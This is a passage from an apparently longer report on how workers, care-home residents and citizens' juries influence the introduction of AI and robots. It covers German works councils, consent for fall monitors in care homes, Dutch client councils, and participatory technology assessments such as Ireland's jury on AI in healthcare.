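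Germany may soon change the procedure. The governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting co-determination, and expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals. A useful compromise could give employers a fixed deadline for conciliation and give works councils the right to veto the removal of a human approval step, even if the machine records nothing about anyone. Councils could then veto more cases, but each case would take less time.

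Many workers have no works council to exercise such a right. In 2015 only 41% of German employees worked in a plant that had one, according to figures cited by Findeisen and colleagues. The share was 89% in plants with more than 500 employees and 9% in those with five to 50. Small plants are also less likely to have a safety engineer who could challenge the integrator. A legal minimum that applies everywhere would help these plants more than a stronger veto. So would model agreements that a three-member council could adopt without months of negotiation.

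A company can also avoid a strong union by building elsewhere. Hyundai's union accuses it of planning to do so, and points out that the Georgia plant is due to grow from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028. The accusation is plausible but hard to prove, because the United States also charges a 15% tariff on Hyundai's imports, which is reason enough to build cars there. The German study shows that plants with councils bought good robots, but it does not show whether companies avoid unions this way, because a survey of German plants would not include a factory built abroad.

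Unions with a veto also sometimes agree to changes. Woo and Kim, in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'*, describe how Hyundai's union consented to an earlier production method that was expected to cut jobs, after the two sides agreed to rely on retirements and reassignment. A company that can expect such a deal has less reason to leave.

Hyundai's Atlas robot will start work in Georgia, where the Korean union does not bargain. It will sort parts there from 2028 and try assembly from about 2030. Managers and engineers at that plant will decide how fast it moves, how close it comes to people and when it has to wait for them, and Hyundai can then present those settings in Korea as proven. The union's new right to information could help if the union asks early for Georgia's records of collisions, emergency stops and human interventions, and has its own engineer read them before Hyundai proposes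 the first robot for a Korean line.

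## How care homes decide and how residents are heard

Care-home residents may live with a machine day and night for the rest of their lives, whereas factory workers who dislike a robot can get away from it at the end of their shift. Many residents have dementia and cannot question a supplier or remember what they agreed to. The staff who might object on their behalf often have no strong union, and many soon leave the job.

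In a small home, the owner or manager often buys a system alone, without a procurement committee or an IT specialist. *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* (Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports on a UK workshop with four older members of the public and four professionals who had done research in care homes. The professionals said that owners and managers often have little or no background in care, although they are legally responsible if something goes wrong. The professionals also doubted that training staff to use a robot would be worthwhile when so many soon leave. Because the older participants came from the general public, the workshop is better evidence of how homes work than of what residents want.

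### Consent for one bedroom

Suppose the manager of an English home with 30 residents and two night carers wants to put acoustic fall monitors in the bedrooms. Ruth, who has dementia and has fallen twice, shares a room with Joan, who does not have dementia. (The home and both women are invented.)

Under England's Mental Capacity Act, staff must start by assuming that Ruth can decide for herself. They assess her capacity separately for each decision. She has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to weigh it, and communicate a choice. Someone who can no longer manage her money may still be able to decide whether she wants a microphone by her bed. Staff should explain the monitor to Ruth in plain words, ideally with the device in front of her and at the time of day when she is most alert.

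If Ruth cannot decide, an attorney she appointed earlier for her health and welfare can decide for her, or a deputy if a court has given them that power. An attorney she appointed only for her finances cannot, and her daughter has no automatic authority as next of kin. If nobody holds these powers, care staff normally decide in Ruth's best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes and whether something less restrictive would work as well, and consult her family where practicable.

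This arrangement gives a lot of power to people with interests of their own. The home may already have bought the monitors and be counting on the staff time they save. Ruth's daughter may lean towards safety because she would feel guilty about another fall, but Ruth would have to live with the device. Carers who know Ruth well might notice that the monitor frightens her, and the professionals in the British workshop said skilled carers can tell how residents who do not speak are feeling. A temporary carer who met her yesterday can't. The home should keep a written record of how Ruth reacts in the first few weeks, and ask someone with no stake in the savings to review the decision.

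It should also ask Ruth again later. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (2024), which draws partly on robot trials with residents of a senior-living community, reports that their wishes changed over time. An agreement from March may not reflect what Ruth wants in October, especially if her dementia has progressed.

Joan understands the monitor and refuses it. The manager would override her refusal by installing it, but leaving it out would deny Ruth whatever protection it offers. A sensor under Ruth's mattress would be a reasonable compromise, because it would report when she leaves her bed without recording Joan. It would not pick up a cry from the bathroom, however. Moving one of them would also work, but a new room can disorientate someone with dementia.

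Under Illinois law, a nursing-home resident who wants a camera in a shared room needs the roommate's written consent, and the roommate can set conditions, such as pointing the camera away from her bed. If the roommate refuses, the home must try to accommodate the resident who wants the camera, for example by offering a move. The law covers devices that residents or their families choose, but homes could sensibly apply the same rule to monitors they buy themselves.

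### The night rounds

Neither Ruth's attorney nor Joan can decide how many night rounds the home keeps. Suppose carers currently look into every room every two hours during a ten-hour night. If a round finds everyone who has fallen, a resident who falls at a random time waits an hour on average. Suppose instead that there are no rounds, and a monitor detects 90% of falls and brings a carer after 15 minutes. The other 10% go unnoticed until morning, which is five hours away on average. The average wait is then 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 300, or about 44 minutes.

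| Arrangement | Average wait after a fall | Longest wait | Rounds that may wake residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds every two hours, no monitor | 60 minutes | 2 hours | 4 |
| Monitor, no rounds | 44 minutes | 10 hours | 0 |
| Monitor and one round halfway through the night | 29 minutes | 5 hours | 1 |

On these made-up figures, dropping every round shortens the average wait but leaves a few residents lying on the floor for most of the night. Keeping one round improves both numbers but causes some broken sleep. For a resident with no monitor, such as Joan, dropping the rounds would raise the average wait from one hour to five.

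Residents could act together to influence the number of rounds. *Inspraak in de Wmcz 2018*, a Dutch guide, distinguishes what residents decide for themselves, as in a care plan, from the shared interests that a council defends. It also describes how residents and relatives who are not on the council can give their views on daily life. Decisions about Ruth's monitor belong mainly in her care plan, and the number of rounds is a matter for the council.

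### What residents' councils can block

Since July 2020, a Dutch law has given client councils, which represent the people who use a care provider, a right of consent on certain subjects. Providers with more than ten care workers must generally have a council. Slingeland's *Wettekst Advies- en instemmingsrecht WMCZ 2018* reproduces the Act's two lists of subjects, one for advice and one for consent. The provider must ask the council's advice on matters such as the budget, mergers and important changes in how care is organised. It needs the council's consent on others, including the procedure for drawing up care plans and general policy on quality, safety and hygiene.

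Technology is on neither list, so the council's power depends on how people classify the project. Installing monitors throughout a home and cutting the rounds looks like a change in general safety policy, which would require consent. A trial in three bedrooms might require neither consent nor advice. In *Wet en werking*, an evaluation of the Act for the Dutch health ministry, Hofman, Kubben and colleagues (2025) found that some managers and council members were unsure which subjects the Act covered, and often gave "general policy" as an example. A provider can reduce this doubt by agreeing to wider rights. Pieter van Foreest's *Medezeggenschapsregeling LCR en locatiemanagement* (2022), one care group's agreement with its local councils, gives them advice and consent rights on everything that directly affects residents at their location, including safety.

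A council that refuses consent must give its reasons in writing, normally after discussing the proposal with the provider. The provider can then ask an independent disputes committee for permission. The committee may grant it only if the refusal was unreasonable or there are weighty reasons for the provider's decision. If the provider goes ahead without consent or permission, the council can void the decision by objecting in writing within a month.

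BoZ (2018), which speaks for care providers' associations, objected before the law took effect that this right was a veto. It is certainly stronger than the right it replaced, because the test in a dispute has changed from whether managers could reasonably depart from the council's advice to whether the council could reasonably refuse. Even on subjects that require only advice, a provider that rejects written advice must explain why. Kaiser has no such duty to its AI task force.

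Residents have weaker collective rights in the other countries compared here:

| Country | Must a home have a residents' body? | Strongest collective right | Would it cover fall monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, generally with more than ten care workers | Consent on listed subjects | Probably, if they change safety policy for the whole home |
| Germany | Generally yes, with a substitute if residents cannot form one | Usually consultation; consent on a few everyday subjects in some states | Probably, but only for consultation |
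| United States (federally funded nursing homes) | No, but residents and families may form councils | A response to their recommendations, with reasons | Yes, if they raise it |
| England | No | No consent right; homes must seek and act on feedback | Only if the home asks or residents complain |

German states now make most of the rules for residents' advisory boards, so the rules vary. The older federal regulation, which many states have replaced, requires managers to discuss with the board any measures to prevent accidents before carrying them out. North Rhine-Westphalia gives boards a right of consent, but that right covers meal planning, leisure activities and house rules. In the United States, a nursing home must consider the views of a resident or family council and respond to its recommendations on care and life in the home. The home does not have to follow the recommendations or consult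 the council before buying a monitor.

In Germany, care home staff can have more power than residents over a monitor in a resident's bedroom. If the system records how quickly carers respond to alerts, as the Ally Cares dashboard does, a works council can refuse consent because the employer could use it to track staff performance. The residents' board can normally only give its opinion about the microphone in the bedroom. A works council might bargain for residents too, but its legal duty is to employees, who could reasonably settle for a promise that managers will not use the response times against them.

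### How the Dutch councils have worked

The Dutch evaluation suggests that a legal right is of limited use without people to exercise it. Of 4,305 care providers that filed reports for 2023, 59% had no client council, and 13% of those admitted that the law required them to have one. That is about 330 providers. Among 669 long-stay providers that were supposed to have a council at each location, 43% did not. (The figures cover disability and mental-health care as well as nursing homes, and some of these providers had a central council instead.)

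Providers often said they could not find council members. Nursing-home councils lose members quickly because many residents stay only a short time, and people with dementia are hard to recruit or consult. The association of small providers told the evaluators that some organisations split up to avoid setting up a council. The association wants to raise the threshold for requiring one from ten care workers to 25. This would spare small homes some paperwork but remove a legal check where managers are most likely to make purchasing decisions alone.

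Where councils exist, they have some influence. In a survey by Hofman and colleagues, 81% of respondents said their council had used its consent right in the previous four years. When a council gave advice, 38% said it never or rarely changed the decision, 40% said it regularly did, and 11% said it often or always did. The respondents, mostly council members, volunteered through their associations, so the results may describe the more active councils. The results also do not show how many changes were important or whether any involved technology.

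Late consultation also limits this influence. The Act requires managers to ask for advice early enough for it to affect the decision, but 22% of council members disagreed that they received clear information in time. Some respondents said managers had in effect decided before involving them. *Toolkit* (2021), a Dutch guide to technology in nursing homes, starts by collecting the needs of residents and staff and includes "go/no-go" points. Before the manager signs a three-year contract, a council could use these points to settle how many falls the monitor may miss.

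### A robot in the dining hall

What a robot does each day depends on who is available to look after it, as well as on any written policy a council has approved. *Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole, 2026) describes the first seven weeks of a 2023 trial in a nursing home near Barcelona. The robot, Temi, has a touchscreen and moves around by itself. The home wanted it to talk to residents, remind them about meals and join in music sessions. Ramirez-Nethersole observed it for about five hours a day, two days a week.

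The home's professionals chose the participants and decided to put the robot in the dining hall used by residents in better health. Thirty of these residents took part, all women. Staff explained the project beforehand, and residents and their families received a plain-language form to sign. Anyone could ignore the robot, but it was in the room where the residents ate and spent much of their free time.

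Two engineers spent most of an afternoon mapping the hall, and the tables and chairs then had to stay in place. The engineers returned only twice to fix problems. The rest of the time, a carer programmed the robot's dialogue from a distance, dealt with faults and rephrased residents' questions. One morning she switched the robot on and went to work in another room. A few minutes later a colleague radioed her to turn it off "because it had gone mad". It was following someone around and not responding to commands.

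The robot also got in the way of care. The woman who led the weekly music session usually held residents' hands, but she couldn't while operating the robot, so staff took it out of the session. It ended up switched off at the back of the hall most of the time. Video calls with relatives seemed to work better, probably because they added something new instead of disrupting an existing activity.

Ramirez-Nethersole concludes that the robot was never autonomous by itself, and that any autonomy belonged to the whole arrangement of people, furniture and machine. This describes what the robot managed to do with help rather than what the home permitted, but it also affects what a permission should include. A rule that the robot "may move freely in the dining hall" is incomplete unless it names someone who can stop the robot and gives them time to watch it. When that person is busy, the robot should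 stay in its charging area.

Residents said little about these choices. Most did not want to be interviewed, because they felt the robot had nothing to do with them and were afraid of saying something ignorant. The two who gave formal interviews asked not to be recorded and wanted to check the notes. A manager could easily mistake this silence for acceptance. The trial covered only one home and one robot. Newer AI would probably handle casual conversation much better than Temi's scripted dialogue, but that would not give the carers more time or make residents more confident about criticising what the home had brought in.

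### What researchers ask residents

People find it easier to judge a machine when they can try it. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) describes how nine residents aged 77 to 94 worked out what they wanted from a robot that could bring a cup of water or pick something up from the floor. *Co-design of Robotic Technology with Care Home Residents and Care Workers* (Frijns, Vetter and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops in Austria with a group of residents, a group of care workers and a mixed group. A working prototype prompted the most responses in the residents' group.

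According to a summary of the study by Frijns and colleagues, the 13 care workers in the Austrian groups most liked the idea of a system that would let them dictate their records, while the 12 residents were more interested in help with exercises, small print and daily news. Residents were more active in the mixed group, probably because the care workers encouraged them. But some residents may hold back criticism in front of people who help them wash and dress, so a home should also hear from them separately.

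Developers can misjudge residents' wishes too. In *Companion robots for older people* (2019), 12 of 17 older people wanted a robot pet to be able to talk, compared with 2 of 18 roboticists. The older group most often chose Joy for All, a toy-like robot cat, while the roboticists most often chose Paro, a robot seal that costs about £5,000. The older people also cared more than the roboticists did about whether the robot obeyed commands.

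The older people in the earlier study lived in supported housing, so the researchers followed up in five care homes. Bradwell's *User-Centered Design of Companion Robot Pets Involving Care Home Resident-Robot Interactions* (2021) covers 65 people: 26 residents, 29 staff and 10 relatives. Residents tried eight robots and toys in small groups. The cat was again the favourite, and most participants said they would keep a robot pet for themselves or the residents. No developers took part, so the evidence that developers disagree with older people comes from the earlier study. Both studies give good reasons to let residents try several products before a home buys one. But residents who like a robot cat have not necessarily agreed that it may record conversations or call a nurse.

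Most of this research is about design and acceptance, and very little tracks how homes decide what a machine may do. One reason is that homes have made few such decisions about robots. Potter (2026), in *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging*, notes that few assistive robots are in everyday use despite years of investment. Fall monitors are already in use, but the Dorset results count falls and night checks without recording whether any resident asked for a different alert setting or how the manager responded. Researchers could learn a lot by following such requests, including those that managers refused.

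### Safety and the freedom to take risks

In the mixed group in Austria, according to the summary, residents felt watched by technology that care workers liked because it made people safer. The workers' view is understandable, since they are responsible for safety. A carer may face an investigation after a fall but is unlikely to face one because a resident has stopped walking to the bathroom at night.

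Choosing when Ruth's monitor should alert a carer involves this conflict. If it sends an alert whenever she sits up, someone may arrive in time to steady her. But Ruth may dislike the visits so much that she stays in bed, loses strength and becomes more likely to fall. If it sends an alert only after she has been out of bed for 15 minutes, she can go to the bathroom alone, but if she falls, she might lie on the floor for that long.

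The more protective setting might also make other residents wait longer for help. If ten people had it and each got up three times a night, the carers would have 30 visits to make. At ten minutes each, the visits would take five of the two carers' combined 20 hours.

Robots that fetch things raise a similar question about whose instructions count. Among the studies of senior living, *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* found that a robot needs to fit the existing "control hierarchy" between caregivers and residents. This makes sense when a nurse knows that a resident could choke on a certain drink, but it could also let staff programme their own preferences into the robot, so that it refuses a second biscuit to someone who understands the risk and wants one anyway. The professionals in the British workshop said that carers are trained to weigh a resident's health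 against their freedom to eat what they want, case by case. A fixed rule would remove that judgement, so the robot should pass disputed requests to a carer, who should have to respect the resident's choice if the resident is able to make it.

A guide to monitoring technology by Niemeijer, Depla and colleagues, *Verantwoorde en zorgvuldige toepassing van toezichthoudende domotica in de residentiële zorg*, treats safety, restriction of freedom and privacy as separate questions. An English home could do the same in Ruth's care plan. She should choose the alert setting herself if she can. If she can't, her attorney or the staff should consider how she lived before. Someone who always insisted on doing things alone would probably accept more risk than her daughter would. The council could agree the default setting and the minimum number of rounds for everyone.

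The plan should also state the risk Ruth or her representative has accepted, and the manager should sign it. Otherwise a night carer who follows the 15-minute setting could be blamed for a fall, and the next carer will quietly switch the monitor back to calling someone every time Ruth sits up.

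## Participatory technology assessment: how it is run and what it has changed

Participatory technology assessment often involves people with no formal role in the decision, whereas a residents' council speaks for people who live with a machine or soon will. Organisers recruit a group to study a technology, question experts, discuss the answers and write recommendations for the decision-makers. Governments, researchers and patient organisations have used the method for subjects from gene technology to asteroids, and more recently for AI in hospitals. The recommendations are almost never binding, so much of the debate about the method is over whether it changes anything.

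### Danish beginnings

In the late 1970s American health officials began to hold "consensus conferences", at which medical experts tried to agree on the value of a treatment. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, borrowed the name in the late 1980s but gave the main role to lay people. About 15 of them prepared over two weekends, chose their questions, heard experts in public and wrote a report together. The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament afterwards kept genetic engineering of animals out of a national research programme, and supporters of the method have cited this ever since. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) dates similar efforts in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to the early 1990s.

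Two older, related methods date from the 1970s, when Peter Dienel in Germany devised the planning cell and Ned Crosby in the United States independently devised the citizens' jury. A planning cell has about 25 randomly chosen members and meets for two to four days. Organisers normally run at least two cells with the same programme. If the cells disagree after hearing the same evidence, the sponsor learns that the result depends on who took part, which a single jury cannot show. *Planning cells in technology research and development* (2024), which gives this history, cites an OECD count of 574 exercises of this general kind worldwide by 2021.

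### Choosing the question

IPPOSI, an Irish platform for patient organisations, scientists and industry, ran a citizens' jury on AI in healthcare from September to December 2024. The 24 jurors spent 12 weeks considering whether Ireland should increase its use of AI in healthcare (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*). IPPOSI prepared the topics by consulting its members, other interested groups and people who had served on its earlier juries.

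Jurors can say no to a question this broad, but their answer is usually too general to set an autonomy level. The jurors endorsed the early use of low-risk, "human-monitored" tools, according to RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare*. "Human-monitored" could mean that a person approves what the tool does or only observes it. A hospital that wanted a jury's help with its AI scribe would have to ask something narrower, such as which orders, if any, the software may place without a doctor reading them first.

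In 2023, an Australian jury of 30 people considered under which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, a wording that allowed them to reject its use entirely. By contrast, the organisers of VI-Screen, a German project already funded to develop an AI infection scanner for hospital entrances, did not ask participants whether the scanner should be built. Participants could discuss their concerns and the conditions for using it, but had no obvious opportunity to say it was a bad idea. An American panel on editing the human genome had a more open question, and its members wanted research limited and deferred until access to healthcare improved.

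Timing is a harder problem. *Planning cells in technology research and development* describes a "participation paradox" in which people become more interested in a project as it gets closer to affecting them, but by then less can be changed. A jury that meets before a hospital chooses an AI scribe will discuss something its members have never used, while one that meets after the hospital has signed a three-year contract may have little to settle beyond the wording of the leaflet. A good time for the jury to meet would be after a short demonstration and before the hospital writes its scoring criteria for vendors.

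### Finding the jurors

More than 500 people expressed interest in the Irish jury, and 371 completed a detailed application. An independent process then selected 24 of them at random, using census data to balance gender, age, location, ethnicity and education. This was fair to the applicants, but they had all volunteered, and census data could not show whether they were more enthusiastic about AI than the wider public.

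Even a randomly chosen jury of 24 can leave out people at unusual risk. If one person in ten has kidney disease, the chance that no juror has it is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. For a condition that affects one person in 20, the chance is about 29%. Organisers worried about such a group should reserve places for it, or at least call some of its members as witnesses.

Open invitations tend to produce a more lopsided group. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a German research university, advertises its public dialogues on posters and in newspapers, and holds them on Saturdays near the shops. *Assessing the effectiveness of citizen participation* (Sörgel, Weinberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 70% of the citizens at the institute's 2023 dialogue on climate protection were men, and that most were middle class with academic backgrounds. Many already had a connection to the institute.

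The organisers of VI-Screen tried to recruit both hospital staff and residents of Homburg, where the hospital is. They drew residents at random from the population register, but the hospital refused a random draw of its employees on data-protection grounds, so they had to advertise in the staff newsletter. Fewer employees came than they wanted. People with little interest in new technology were also missing. Participants received €50 for each nine-hour day. Most were satisfied with this, but the organisers recommended paying more in future. They also recommended visiting or telephoning people who ignore the first letter.

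### Briefing and witnesses

Jurors need enough background to question experts, and someone has to choose both the background material and the experts. A sponsor who invites only enthusiasts can influence the verdict without interfering in the vote. The Irish jurors attended six online sessions, with witnesses from healthcare, ethics, technology and patient advocacy. A separate panel oversaw the process, which was a sensible safeguard because IPPOSI's members include industry.

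One member of that panel, Richard Greene, was chief clinical information officer of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. Someone in his position can warn organisers about impractical questions and explain the verdict to colleagues who might carry it out. But he also worked for an organisation that the jury might want to restrain. His presence is acceptable on a mixed panel, but letting the HSE choose most of the members would be a mistake.

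A scientist developing the scanner led the information part of two of VI-Screen's eight sessions, and outside speakers led it in the other six. This seems a reasonable balance, since participants could try the prototype and needed someone who understood it. The greater risk is that every expert accepts the same assumptions and, as Lucivero and colleagues described, nobody invites the jurors to challenge them. Organisers could leave two places in the programme open and let jurors choose who fills them after hearing the first witnesses.

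### Deliberation, verdict and reply

The Irish jurors met in Tallaght, near Dublin, for a weekend in November 2024. They drafted recommendations in small groups, then discussed and revised them together. They completed 19 that weekend and six more through online votes in December.

Jurors rated each recommendation "love it", "like it", "live with it", "lament it" or "loathe it", and it passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three. With all 24 jurors voting, a recommendation needed 20 acceptances, so five objectors could block it. This rule protects minorities better than a simple majority, but it also encourages cautious wording, because a recommendation that everyone can "live with" passes as easily as one that everyone loves. A minister who reads only the final list cannot tell the two apart, so organisers should publish the full count beside each recommendation.

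Finally, someone with power has to respond. Kaplan and colleagues belong to ECAST, an American network of universities, science museums and policy groups that treats "results and integration" as a full phase of its method. Even so, it can still lose a sponsor. ECAST had designed and scheduled five public deliberations on nuclear waste for the US Department of Energy, but the project ended after a change of president. Most organisers deal with decision-makers who have no duty to respond. The Irish jurors sent an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise in February 2025, but had no right to a reply.

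### What became of the Irish recommendations

In April 2025 the health minister, Jennifer Carroll MacNeill, told parliament that the jury's recommendations would "help inform" a national strategy on AI in health (Oireachtas, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She launched the strategy on 11 March 2026 (HSE, *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare*, 2026).

The jury had asked for such a strategy by 2026, but the government had already promised one in its programme of January 2025, a month before the jury published its verdict. The officials quoted in gov.ie's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland's first national AI for Care Strategy* mention patients and "other stakeholders" but not the jury. In *Strategy meets reality*, Ward (2026), a partner at the consultancy EY, calls the strategy "grounded in" the jury's recommendations but doesn't identify anything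 that the jury changed.

| What the jury wanted | Position in late 2026 | Can the jury take credit? |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy by 2026 | Launched in March 2026 | Not for the decision to have one; perhaps for some of the content |
| Human oversight | A guiding principle of the strategy | Hard to tell, because EU lawmakers had adopted oversight rules in 2024 |
| An independent statutory regulator for AI in healthcare | Fifteen authorities share the work under the AI Act; no dedicated health regulator announced | No |
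| A right to be told about AI, and a choice of care without it where feasible | National guidance on what patients should expect; no added right in the national AI bill | Perhaps for some of the guidance |

Human oversight mattered most to the jurors, and a computing professor told Newstalk that it was central to all their recommendations. The strategy addresses this concern with the general principle of a "human in the loop", but it doesn't specify whether a person in a hospital must approve each action or may simply watch. A jury could therefore claim success on this point without having changed any autonomy level.

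The government did not adopt the regulator the jurors had asked for. In August 2026 The Irish Times (2026) described a model with 15 authorities, and the government appointed a board for a national AI Office to coordinate their work. Ireland's human rights commission had warned parliament in May that the planned oversight might lack independence, according to IHREC's *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026). Dividing oversight among authorities has some advantages, because a health body knows more about hospitals than a general AI office does. But the jurors appear to have received no public explanation of the government's choice.

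In summer 2026 HIQA, the authority that sets standards for Irish health and social care, issued the country's first national guidance on using AI in these services. The guidance is partly meant to tell patients what to expect. HIQA also held its own public consultations and focus groups, so it is hard to tell how much the jury contributed. HIQA noted that the bill putting the EU AI Act into effect in Ireland would add no national requirements. The bill would therefore give patients no new right to refuse AI.

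Consulting a jury also did not satisfy health unions, which complained that the HSE had "ploughed ahead" with the strategy without properly consulting the workers who would use the technology (*Health unions say HSE has ‘ploughed ahead’ with AI strategy*, The Irish Times, 2026). Their complaint is fair even if the jury was excellent, because twenty-four members of the public can judge what patients should be told but can't be expected to know which tasks a night nurse has no time to check.

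Ireland may hold a larger exercise. Parliament's AI committee recommended a Citizens' Assembly in both its interim reports, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliament's resolutions for earlier assemblies committed the government to respond to each recommendation. A similar commitment would have helped the IPPOSI jurors more than another weekend of discussion.

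### What people decide after hearing the evidence

In 2019, a patient-safety research centre in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, asked two juries whether AI should be less accurate if that made its decisions easier to explain. They recruited 18 people in Coventry and 18 in Manchester, and each jury met for five days.

The jurors compared three imaginary systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second gave partial explanations and was about as accurate as an expert. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The jurors voted on which system they would prefer for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

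Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the jurors put accuracy first in the two medical cases and valued explanation at least as much as accuracy in the other two. A stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly, while a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve the next application or challenge unfair treatment. The jurors also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias.

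These results differ from those of the survey by Busch and colleagues, in which most patients put explanation ahead of accuracy. This may be because the jurors knew how much accuracy would be lost for each explanation, and had days to think about who the loss would harm. But the two studies also differed in their countries, participants and wording, so deliberation may not be the cause. Neither jury had a comparison group that answered the same questions without the briefing.

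For some urgent decisions, well-informed patients might choose a more accurate AI system over one that can explain its results. A hospital policy that lets AI act alone only when it can explain its results may therefore not match what these patients want. The jurors did not decide whether a doctor should have to approve the result, and someone who accepts an unexplained diagnosis may still want a doctor to check it before treatment begins.

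### Changes to a design

The VI-Screen scanner would use video and other contactless measurements to look for signs of respiratory infection in everyone who enters a hospital. Visitors and staff would have little chance to avoid it, which is also the problem with a robot in a shared corridor. In September 2022, 41 people took part in the project's two planning cells. The organisers had hoped for 50, but a new wave of Covid-19 kept some away.

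Each cell met for eight 90-minute sessions over two days. An expert spoke and answered questions for about half an hour, and then five small groups discussed set questions without a moderator. The groups presented their ideas, and each participant divided a fixed number of points among the ideas. The organisers reshuffled the groups after every session, which makes it harder for one confident person to dominate the same few people.

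The topics came mainly from the project's application for ethics approval. They included data protection, misuse and the areas of life where a scanner could acceptably run by itself. Six months after the meetings, the organisers gave the participants' report to the developers, who added what they considered usable to a document called "Framework Conditions". The developers intended this document to guide later versions of the scanner, including one that might operate autonomously.

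This is better evidence of influence than a polite letter from a minister, because we can identify the document that changed. But the revised rules were for a prototype scanner. When the planning cells met, its developers had not yet begun the AI analysis that would show whether it could detect an infection. Nobody could therefore test whether the participants' advice made the scanner safer, or whether a hospital would follow the rules.

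No second team developed the same scanner without public advice, so the developers might have added some of these rules anyway. The participants' main recommendations resembled the results of national opinion surveys. The organisers took this as a sign that the group was reasonably typical, despite its size, but acknowledged that it could also mean the recommendations were not very specific. If so, the developers might have learned much of this more cheaply from a survey.

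The team that ran the planning cells also evaluated them. It was candid about their weaknesses and, to address the narrow agenda, proposed that a separate group of randomly chosen citizens review the draft questions before the main groups met. It also recommended that research funders require developers to record why they rejected any advice. Both steps would cost little compared with developing a scanner and would help show whether the participants had made a difference.

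### Evidence from governments

The widest comparison of policy effects comes from CIT-PART, an EU-funded project on how eight European countries, the European Commission, Canada and the OECD made policy on xenotransplantation, the use of animal cells, tissues and organs in people. Xenotransplantation has little to do with AI, but it involves a similar mix of medical benefit, ethical objections and risks to others, since an animal virus could spread beyond the patient who accepted the transplant.

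CORDIS's *Participatory technology assessment* reports that experts dominated the advice and that only a minority of governments commissioned public participation. In a few cases academics organised it on their own initiative, but this had no effect on policy. Scientists and industry had a very strong influence and helped make organ shortages and national competitiveness the main subjects of debate. Ethicists usually had a minor role, and animal-welfare groups struggled to take part.

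A government that asks for public advice may already be more willing to change its mind, so the comparison doesn't establish that participation works when a government commissions it. It does give organisers good reason to find a decision-maker before they recruit jurors. If a university runs a hospital jury without the agreement of the hospital's AI committee, the jury could produce excellent recommendations that nobody in the hospital reads.

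Ontario tried a more permanent arrangement. In 2009 and 2010, a 14-person citizens' panel met five times to advise the provincial committee that recommended which health technologies public insurance should cover. The panel emphasised values such as universal access, choice and quality of care. Julia Abelson and colleagues later found that it mainly influenced how much attention the committee paid to such values. It was harder to link the panel to a different decision on any particular technology. The effect was modest, but the values a committee considers can affect many later decisions, and a panel that meets repeatedly has time to learn how the committee works.

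NASA's asteroid forums are a more striking example, but weaker evidence of public influence than they seem. The agency was deciding whether to send a robotic mission to capture a whole small asteroid or to collect a boulder from a larger one. In 2014 ECAST brought together 186 people at two sites to discuss this choice and other questions about asteroids. Most preferred the boulder mission, and NASA chose it in 2015, but its engineers also had technical reasons for the choice. Because the public and the engineers agreed, we can't tell which of them persuaded NASA, and the agency abandoned the mission two years later. A case where the two groups disagreed and the agency explained whose advice it followed would be much better evidence.

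### Measuring the effects

Many evaluators count participants and ask whether they enjoyed the event. Sörgel and colleagues developed a more demanding scheme for the dialogues in Karlsruhe. The team looks separately for effects on citizens, researchers and the institute's managers during the event, soon afterwards and in the longer term. It uses questionnaires, interviews and observation, and follows people for about nine months.

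Some of its measures would work well in a hospital. Observers can record what share of the speaking time goes to people other than the researchers, which may show that a planned discussion was mostly a lecture. Evaluators can ask which topics the organisers excluded and whether managers later changed their priorities. A hospital could adapt this by checking whether its written permission for an AI system changed after a jury, including which actions need approval, what counts as a serious error, and who may change the settings.

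The scheme takes a lot of staff time because it follows everyone for nine months, and Sörgel and colleagues accept that a small organisation would have to use a simpler version. Several observers coded the same notes and discussed their differences, but didn't calculate how often they had agreed. More importantly, the scheme has no comparison group, so a new budget or a news story could be the reason a manager's priorities change after a dialogue.

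The kinds of effect therefore need separate assessment:

| Effect | Evidence | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and opinions | The British jurors gave detailed reasons and distinguished between uses | None for these juries; some "deliberative polls" elsewhere compare participants with similar people who stayed at home |
| Design | VI-Screen's developers changed their framework document | None |
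| Decisions | Results vary: some influence on criteria in Ontario, none from the academic-led exercises in CIT-PART | Other countries in CIT-PART, but they differed in many other ways |
| Safety | None of these studies measured injuries or errors | None |

The gap on safety is serious but hard to fill. Suppose each hospital in a group renews 20,000 prescriptions a year and makes 20 serious errors. If consulting a jury reduced these to 16, comparing two hospitals would not show whether the jury had helped, because chance alone often produces a difference of four. Researchers would need to observe about 18 hospitals with a jury and 18 without for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Even this assumes that the hospitals are otherwise alike and find all their errors.

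An easier first study would test whether juries change decisions. Researchers could randomly choose which of 20 hospitals consult a jury before configuring the same AI scribe, then compare the settings. If the settings differed between the two groups, a larger study of errors would be worth funding. Otherwise, there would be little reason to expect this use of juries to affect safety.

### Advice without power

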